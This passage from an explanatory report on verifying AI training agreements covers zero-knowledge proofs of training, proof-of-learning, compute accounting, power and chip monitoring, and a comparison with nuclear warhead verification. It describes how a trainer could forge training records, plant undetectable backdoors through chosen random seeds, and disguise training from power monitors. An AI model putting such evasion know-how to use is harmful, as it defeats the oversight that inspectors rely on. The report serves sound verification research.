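
In a zero-knowledge proof of training, B first commits to the dataset, the training program, the starting weights $W_0$ and a seed for the random numbers. For each update, B then proves that

1. the batch consists of the committed examples that the seed selects for this step,
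2. the model's outputs and the gradients for that batch are correct,
3. the program's update rule turns $W_t$ into $W_{t+1}$, and
4. $W_t$ matches the last published root and $W_{t+1}$ matches the next one.

The proofs form a chain from $W_0$ to the declared weights. B can fold them into one short proof, because each new proof can also certify the previous one. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a trainer bound in this way can't swap in a forbidden example, skip or reorder updates, change settings such as the step size, or exceed a quota on some kind of data.

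Such proofs take far more computation than proofs of a single answer, since a training run contains many updates and each depends on the one before. The first practical systems handled little more than logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. *zkDL* (2023) extended the idea to deep networks. Kaizen (2024) made the proofs easier to combine over many updates. It handled VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights in the version tested. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each update, so proving a run of 10,000 updates would take about 104 days.

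By late 2026 provers could handle much larger models, but only for a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that VeriLoRA, a system for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Memory is another constraint, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value. One step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

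Training a model from scratch changes every weight, and nobody has proved a full update of a large language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving such a run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Some proofs don't cover the training history. Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to the finished model and then prove its loss on text that the auditor chooses afterwards. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, and the main operations for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds to prove. But this establishes only a score claim, and A would learn nothing about B's data or computation. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025)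 instead gives a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for a committed dataset. This suits models that have a single best set of weights, which large neural networks generally don't.

### Rerunning random parts of the run

Proof-of-learning, introduced by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues in 2021, takes less computation because the verifier reruns only a sample of the training. The owner, B, saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data order, settings and random seeds. The verifier, A, picks some intervals at random, reruns the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If B saves 100 checkpoints and A reruns five intervals, A does 5% of the original computation. If 20 of the intervals are false, A has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one.

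Proof-of-learning was meant to settle who owns a model. A thief would have to invent a training history, which should take at least as much computation as training. That doesn't deter B, which can afford a second run to hide the first. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes how a forger can make up the data, start from dishonest initial weights, or write the sequence of checkpoints first and then look for data and algorithms that seem to connect them.

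Rounding depends on the order of operations, so an honest rerun rarely matches the record exactly. This forces A to accept small differences, which helps forgers. If B fixes the order of every operation, A can demand an exact match. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found that this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, depending on the length of the text.

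Finer records also help A catch false updates. Suppose a run has 100,000 updates and B falsifies 1,000 in a row. If A reruns one of 100 long intervals, it has about a 1% chance of picking the falsified one. If B has recorded every update separately and A reruns a random 1% of them, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 4 in 100,000. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built such a system and tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For each update, it records hashes of the data, the optimiser's state and a small set of weighted sums of the weights, then signs the record and links it to the last one. A change that leaves all those sums intact must alter many weights at once, so it's harder to hide. For the 2-billion-weight model, checking 1% of updates made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

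Liu and Sharma designed the system for published research, and it relies on assumptions that A could not make. The verifier must have the starting weights. To keep the overhead low, the trainer's own machine runs a disguised program that signs the records. The system is secure only if the trainer cannot alter or imitate that program, and a state probably could.

Recomputation also exposes what B wants to hide, since whoever reruns an interval needs the weights and the data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, draw on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. In that proposal, chips occasionally save a copy of their weights, and the owner must later show which training run produced those weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall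 order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively favours reruns at isolated sites, with zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative if they mature.

### Sampling with zero-knowledge proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining the two methods, so that B reruns the sampled steps itself and proves the results in zero knowledge. During training, B publishes hashes of intermediate values from every layer. Before the run, A commits to a secret random seed that determines which steps B must prove, and A reveals it only when B's record is final. Devices owned by A also hash the traffic between B's machines. Without these devices, B could produce a consistent record of a run that never took place.

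Their design also keeps B's training methods secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally disclose the training procedure, because the verifier needs it to check them. In their design, A sees only a hash of the procedure, and B proves that each sampled step followed it.

For a $100 million run of a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that B's training costs would rise by 2% to 10%, mostly to make the computation repeatable. A mixture of small and large checks would add about $326,000. Proving one whole step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Nobody has built the system yet. The team lists thirteen open problems, thinks a working prototype would take about three years, and warns that the system would need a redesign if it couldn't prove gradients at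 scale. The basic version doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models.

Sampling has a more basic weakness. If A checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, A will miss a single false step 99% of the time, and B may need only one. B could train honestly for a while, replace the weights with those of a secret model in one step, and train honestly from there. A could respond by requiring proof that every update was small, which should take much less computation than proving that every update was correct. B would then have to spread the replacement over many steps, and sampling would probably find at least one of them.

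### Data made to pass the test

Even a proof that covers every step shows only that B ran a certain program on certain data. The attack by Luck and colleagues mentioned earlier exploits this. In one version, an insurer wants to refuse nearly every claim but must pass an accuracy test whose cases it already knows. It puts the test cases in its training data with the right answers, surrounds each with slightly altered copies marked "refuse", and trains a decision tree in the ordinary way. The tree classifies every test case correctly and refuses almost every other claim. Comparing the training data with the test data may not reveal this, because the insurer can add more copies of the test cases until the two datasets look alike. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

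Choosing the test questions after B has committed to the model prevents this attack, but it doesn't protect rules about the training method. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Luck and colleagues defeat a proof of differential privacy by copying a record many times, so that the copies together have a lot of influence even though each has little.

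B can evade a ban on weapons data in a similar way. Even if B proves that a public classifier flagged almost none of the committed documents, B may have rewritten documents until the classifier missed them. A would do better with a list of approved documents, since B can prove that every training example came from the list. But the states would have to agree on a very large list, and B couldn't train on any private data that it didn't want to show.

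### Computation from outside the run

A limit on operations can fail in a similar way if B brings in the results of earlier computation, most simply through the starting weights. B could train a model in secret with 100 times the permitted computation, declare the result as $W_0$, and give a valid proof of a short final run. To prevent this, the agreement can require B to generate $W_0$ from a seed by a published formula and prove that it did. This takes little computation compared with proving the run, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still count it as unfinished work, partly because the formula has to specify every detail of how the numbers are generated and rounded. When B fine-tunes an existing model, the new run has to start from the final root of a run that A has already checked.

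Training data can also carry in computation. Suppose B secretly trains a model with 700 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and has it write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, on which B then trains M. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token and writing takes two:

| Work | Operations | Declared? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the secret model | $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
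| Writing the solutions | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| Training M, with 70 billion weights | $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |

B's proof that M's training run took $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations would be correct, but producing M took about 150 times as many operations in total. M would probably be weaker than the secret model but stronger than the same run on ordinary text could have made it.

The agreement could count the work of any model that writes training data. B would then have to prove which declared model wrote each synthetic document, as it does for any identity claim. But B could label the secret model's text as human writing, and A has no reliable way to tell. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model trains on its own attempts, and another model often grades them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that B commit to the random seeds, so that the attempts can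 be reproduced, and supply a separate training record for the grader.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

If B could freely choose the random numbers used in training, it could plant one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier and still give a valid proof of training.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together. The trainer would object to letting the verifier supply them alone, because the verifier could then plant a backdoor in the trainer's model.

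The two states can generate a seed jointly with a longer version of the coin toss described earlier, a method that Manuel Blum devised in the early 1980s:

1. B commits to its data and training program, and to a random string $r_B$.
2. A sends a random string $r_A$.
3. The seed is $r_A \oplus r_B$, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

If B's string is 10110010 and A's is 01101100, the seed is 11011110. B can't change its string after seeing A's, and A chooses without knowing B's, so the seed is random if either side is honest. B can prove in zero knowledge that it used the right seed without revealing $r_B$, which keeps the starting weights secret.

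B could still refuse to continue when it dislikes the seed. Quitting gives B very little advantage with a whole seed, though it gave B a large one with a single coin. A million restarts would let B choose about 20 bits of a 256-bit seed, whereas a backdoor requires a hidden pattern across a huge number of random values. The agreement can also treat a refusal as a breach.

The seed must determine every random choice in the run, including the starting weights and the order of the data. B must also commit to its data before A sends $r_A$, because otherwise B could search for data that has the effect it wants with that particular seed. Even then, a joint seed only stops B from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers. B can still add training examples that teach M to respond to a password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that verified training works best when the trainer supplies only computing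 power, and becomes much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise. Here B supplies both, since it chooses the data, the program and the architecture.

### Which rules a declared run can settle

For some rules, a complete and honest record of M's own run is enough. For others, A has to know what else B ran:

| Rule | Evidence A needs |
|---|---|
| Training began from fresh random weights | The declared run |
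| M's run used at most $C$ operations | The declared run |
| Every training document came from an approved list | The declared run |
| No training document teaches weapons chemistry | The declared run, and a reliable way to recognise such documents |
| At most $C$ operations went into M, including other models' work | Every run that could have supplied weights or data |
| B has trained no new models since a set date | All of B's computing |

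A limit on the operations in M's own run may be the easiest of these to check, because most ways of exceeding it leave obvious traces. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the necessary checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000. If M has wider layers than B declared, its weights won't fit the declared shape when B opens part of the commitment. Extra updates show up in the traffic between machines. If B trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as it committed to, $Q$ random checks of the batches find the excess with probability

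$$1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

Seven checks therefore give A a 99% chance of exposing a run in which B used twice the declared data. If B used only 10% more than it declared, A needs 49 checks for the same chance.

For the last two rules in the table, Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for chip time. B declares what its chips did, A verifies what it can, and the unverified hours must be too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 20,000 chips provides about 175 million chip-hours a year, and training a model with 405 billion weights takes about 10 million. A would have to verify more than 94% of the year's hours to rule out one such run.

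*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that, it argues, ordinary use of a model naturally has and frontier training can't have. A might then be able to rule out a large training run without seeing B's confidential work or learning what the chips were doing in every hour. This would help A enforce a ban on new training, but not a limit on all the computation behind M. A secret model that writes training data for M is doing inference, which would pass the check.

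## From one declared model to everything a state runs

To enforce a ban on new training or a limit on all the computation behind M, A must verify that B has trained and run nothing relevant beyond what it declared (the no-other-model claim). B cannot prove this just by exchanging messages with A, whatever cryptography they use.

### Why messages are not enough

Imagine two versions of B. The honest one has only M. The dishonest one also has a second model, N, on undeclared machines with no connection to the ones that answer A. It replies to every question exactly as the honest B would. A receives the same messages with the same probabilities in both cases, so it must accept both equally often. If $\alpha$ is the chance that A rejects the honest B and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts the dishonest one, then

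$$\alpha + \beta = 1$$

A could do just as well by tossing a coin. The argument depends on three premises, each with a limit that A might exploit.

B must be able to keep N without A noticing. Copying a file leaves no trace in the original, and a 140-gigabyte model fits on a pocket drive. B can't prove that it has deleted a model, since it could have kept a copy. But a stored model does nothing until B runs it, which requires chips, and training a similar model requires a great many chips.

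B's proofs also give A no information about N, because they are only about M's committed weights. The exception would be a chip that issues a certificate for every job it runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might force a chip to do this. A would then be trusting the hardware, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough.

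Finally, N must leave no mark on B's declared work. This holds if N has its own machines, but on shared machines N takes up time, memory and energy. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes Mauricio Baker's proposal to use this by challenging a chip's memory or requiring proof that B has erased it. For example, A could fill the memory with random data and demand pieces of it back too quickly for B to fetch them from elsewhere. A chip that passes has no room for N, but A can challenge only the chips it knows about.

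A therefore has to count something that B can't copy, such as chips, electric power or network capacity. A still can't verify the absolute claim, because two 80-gigabyte chips can hold a model of M's size, and nobody can account for every pair of chips in a large country. A realistic agreement would instead limit how many operations B could hide.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. A state may want to show that an object is a real warhead before dismantling it, without revealing its design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) and developed it further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

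The measurement uses detectors full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. They contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. For a single warhead, compared with a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, the steps are as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a dose of neutrons that would produce 1,200 bubbles in a detector with nothing in front of it.
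2. The host knows that its warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles. In secret, it exposes two detectors until each contains 500.
3. The inspector chooses at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
4. The host exposes both warheads to the agreed dose, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If the warheads match, both detectors end up with about 1,200 bubbles, whatever the warheads' design. If the second object is a fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 900 bubbles, its detector ends up with about 1,400. The count normally varies by only about $\sqrt{1200} \approx 35$, so a difference of 200 is obvious. A full inspection uses many detectors and repeats the test from several angles.

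The random variation reveals nothing either. Counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the spread of the total depends on 1,200 and not on how it divides into 500 and 700. An inspector could produce the same numbers with an empty beam, which serves the same purpose as the simulator in a mathematical proof.

A cheating host could prepare one detector with 300 bubbles to suit the fake, but the inspector's random choice puts it behind the wrong object half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, give a bound for $n$ objects, including the reference. If a mismatched object and detector pass with probability at most $\beta$, a cheating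 host escapes with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19%. Cheating is also risky for the host, because a mismatch can reveal something about the design. Their experiment used blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads, and seven detectors were enough to tell significantly different arrangements from a matching one.

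All of this depends on the reference warhead being genuine. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors pick one from a missile or bomber in active service, where a state is unlikely to keep fakes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls authenticating the reference an open question, because a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile.

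The comparison is easier for AI, since B can prove in zero knowledge that two commitments contain the same weights. Counting is harder. A state that dismantles a warhead has one fewer, because the scarce material in it can't be in two places, whereas B may still have a copy of M after deleting it. The protocol also doesn't reveal warheads that the host never presents. Existing agreements between the United States and Russia relied on counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. These are much harder to hide than warheads, and their nearest equivalent for AI is the data centre.

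### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the method described earlier, the chip time that A can't verify must be too short for a forbidden run. Based on the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, A could check a known data centre like this:

1. B declares every job in confidence, including its code, data, weights and running time.
2. A picks jobs at random and reruns parts of them on a trusted cluster. This tests the declared results and shows how long the work should have taken.
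3. Network taps record random samples of the data passing between B's chips, while sensors measure power or other physical signals.
4. A looks for jobs that ran more slowly than necessary, and for power or traffic that the declared work doesn't explain.

The trusted cluster is a small group of computers that both sides guard. A supplies and runs the machines, so it can trust the results. B controls the outer room, supervises the operators and limits how much data leaves. Rerunning confirms that the declared work took place, and taps and sensors are meant to show that no other work did.

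Declared and actual operation counts are hard to compare. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as $10^{25}$ operations may have used $1.5\times10^{25}$. If A ignores the repeats, a third of the work looks hidden, but if A accepts them without checking, B can pass off hidden work as repeats. B could also declare a deliberately inefficient program and do hidden work in the time that a faster version would save. A therefore needs B's code and a good estimate of how fast it could run, and Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved problems.

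A cruder check is to limit network speed. If the agreement capped the links between small groups of chips at one gigabit per second, B could serve M but would struggle to train a large model. In ordinary training on many chips, separate copies of the model have to combine their gradients for every update. One set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so for M it would take the same 19 minutes to cross such a link as a copy of the model. A three-month run could therefore include only about 7,000 updates, but a thousand-token answer would cross in a tiny fraction of a second. Training methods that send less data would weaken the limit.

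### How accurate the accounts must be

Suppose B has a site with 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this speed. If A can't account for 8% of the site, or 800 chips, the work it could have missed in a year is

$$800 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

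*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects proposals for international agreements whose outright limits on a training run range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The table shows how much unexplained work over a year would reach each limit, on the same assumptions.

| Limit on operations | Share of one 10,000-chip site | Share of a million chips | Chips needed at a hidden site |
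|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 0.8% | 0.008% | 79 |
| $10^{25}$ | 8% | 0.08% | 790 |
| $10^{26}$ | 79% | 0.8% | 7,900 |
| $10^{27}$ | More than the whole site | 8% | 79,000 |

For a limit of $10^{25}$, A would have to explain more than 92% of the work at a single site. If B had a million chips and could combine leftover time from all its sites, A would have to explain more than 99.92%. Faults and poor records will leave even an honest B with some time it can't explain, so A needs a margin between that amount and a forbidden amount. Errors of a few percent are tolerable for a limit of $10^{27}$ but not for a much lower one.

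### Recomputing answers on different machines

Much of the work at such a site will be answering questions, and A can check the answers by giving M the same questions again. As with rerunning training, the results may differ because rounding depends on the order of additions. With three significant digits, $100 + 0.4$ rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order can depend on how many other requests a chip is handling, as well as on the chip's design and software.

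A small difference can change one token and everything after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which the same models ran on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models always picked the most likely token, yet accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9% and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. On essentially every problem, the reasoning models' answers diverged within about the first 100 tokens.

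Engineers can remove the effect of other requests by fixing the order of operations, but this makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. A can then demand an exact match if it uses the same chips and software as B. *LLM-42* (2026) limits the slowdown to requests that need to be reproducible. For those, it generates text in the usual way, periodically compares it with a replay that uses a fixed order of operations, and goes back if the two differ.

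Neither method gives matching results on different chip designs, which matters if B uses chips that A can't buy or doesn't trust. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the problem of reproducing one chip's rounding exactly, which is hard because manufacturers leave many details of the arithmetic unspecified. A can also settle for an approximate check, feeding B's whole reply to M in a single pass and testing whether each token was a likely choice given the ones before it, so one mismatched token doesn't cause mismatches in the rest.

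An approximate check is probably good enough for accounting, where A mainly wants to know that M did the work and how long it took. It also takes little computing. If B's 10,000 chips only answer questions and A reruns one reply in a thousand, the trusted cluster needs the computing power of roughly ten chips. The spot-check formula gives the chance of catching false replies, but a correct reply does not rule out other work on the same chip.

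### What a power meter can rule out

Metering energy is an unreliable way to find what B runs beyond the declared model, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which B controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range in energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100 chip.

Suppose A knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each operation then took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data, while a hidden 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51. B can run the declared work cheaply, let A assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference. Each declared operation frees enough energy for about two hidden ones:

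$$\frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.1$$

The hidden work must also fit into the time the chip has left. The table gives the resulting worst cases as shares of the chip's peak capacity for declared work. The first share exceeds 100% because 8-bit work runs faster. The last column applies each share to the 10,000-chip site.

| What A knows or assumes, each row adding to the last | Hidden work A can't exclude | Operations a year at the site |
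|---|---|---|
| The power used and the number format of the declared work | 116% | $3.7\times10^{26}$ |
| The clock speed, and the energy the declared work takes when A reruns it | 34% | $1.1\times10^{26}$ |
| The hidden work resembles either of two measured language-model workloads | 7.1% | $2.2\times10^{25}$ |
| The chip is in use throughout | 5.9% | $1.9\times10^{25}$ |

Even the last row allows nearly twice the $10^{25}$ operations in the example. It also depends on knowing the clock speed, and no deployable method exists for finding it. The first row is pessimistic, since its lowest-energy operations multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. But in a real test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity within the energy use of an honest run. They measured single chips and give no bound for a whole data centre, so the last column is only a rough guide.

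A meter may be better at showing what kind of work a machine is doing. In large training runs, chips compute together and then exchange gradients, so power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that tracks this drifting rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each update, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

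These figures are for a data centre whose main job, which uses 90% of its AI power, switches from answering questions to training. The simulation treats smaller background training runs as normal, so it doesn't show that A would notice a hidden run on 8% of the site.

A could use sensors on individual chips to look for smaller runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current one chip drew during declared work, then looked for anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so A would have to combine their readings or demand much stronger evidence before investigating.

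The method also has the warhead protocol's weakness, as Kimpson points out. It needs a reference recording, and B controls the chip while A makes the recording. When training made up 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work. A would have to supervise the recording process carefully, then test the monitor on training that closely resembles declared work.

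### Chips in places A doesn't know about

Taps and sensors can't help with a site that A never finds. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them, because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 chips of the kind in the example. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. But a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container that looks like ordinary equipment from outside.

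If the owner tries to hide the site, they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A could therefore have some confidence in a limit of $10^{27}$, which 79,000 chips would take a year to reach, but it could not rely on searching for sites to enforce a limit of $10^{24}$, which 79 chips could reach in the same time.

Tracking the chips from the factory is more promising. One company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and three make the fast memory those chips need, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. A could then choose registered chips at random and ask to see them. If B had moved 1% of a million chips to a hidden site, 300 checks would give A a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If B had moved only the 790 needed for $10^{25}$ operations in a year, A would need about 3,800 checks for the same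 chance.

The register would have gaps at first, because the chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect about a million to remain unexplained after further work. If those million chips matched the ones in the example, they could perform more than ten runs of $10^{27}$ operations a year.

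### Inspectors, informants and readiness

People can reveal hidden projects that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate ways to check every part of an agreement. If 50 people know about a hidden project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 18% if ten people know. A state would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the real chances may be much lower. Intelligence agencies can work without B's consent, but A may be unable to show other states its evidence without exposing its sources.

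These methods are also the closest to being usable. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought these methods could give some assurance with little preparation, whereas B could probably get around technical checks until research had progressed substantially. Their list of unfinished work includes suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters, and software to compare the taps' records with B's declarations. Scher and Thiergart had rated compute accounting as medium in feasibility, with a timescale of under a year. That now looks optimistic, since the sensor studies of late 2026 still rely on single chips and simulations.

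By May 2026, researchers had a prototype for recomputing answers despite rounding differences, but the *AViD Workshop 2026* report still says many of the approaches discussed there are not ready for use at scale. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* calls for voluntary trials in working data centres. It also notes that Australia has one office with experience of nuclear verification and another that evaluates AI, but nothing connecting them. Other states would need to build similar expertise before they could send inspectors who understood what they were inspecting.

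Even with better instruments, A would still have to decide how much unexplained work to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.
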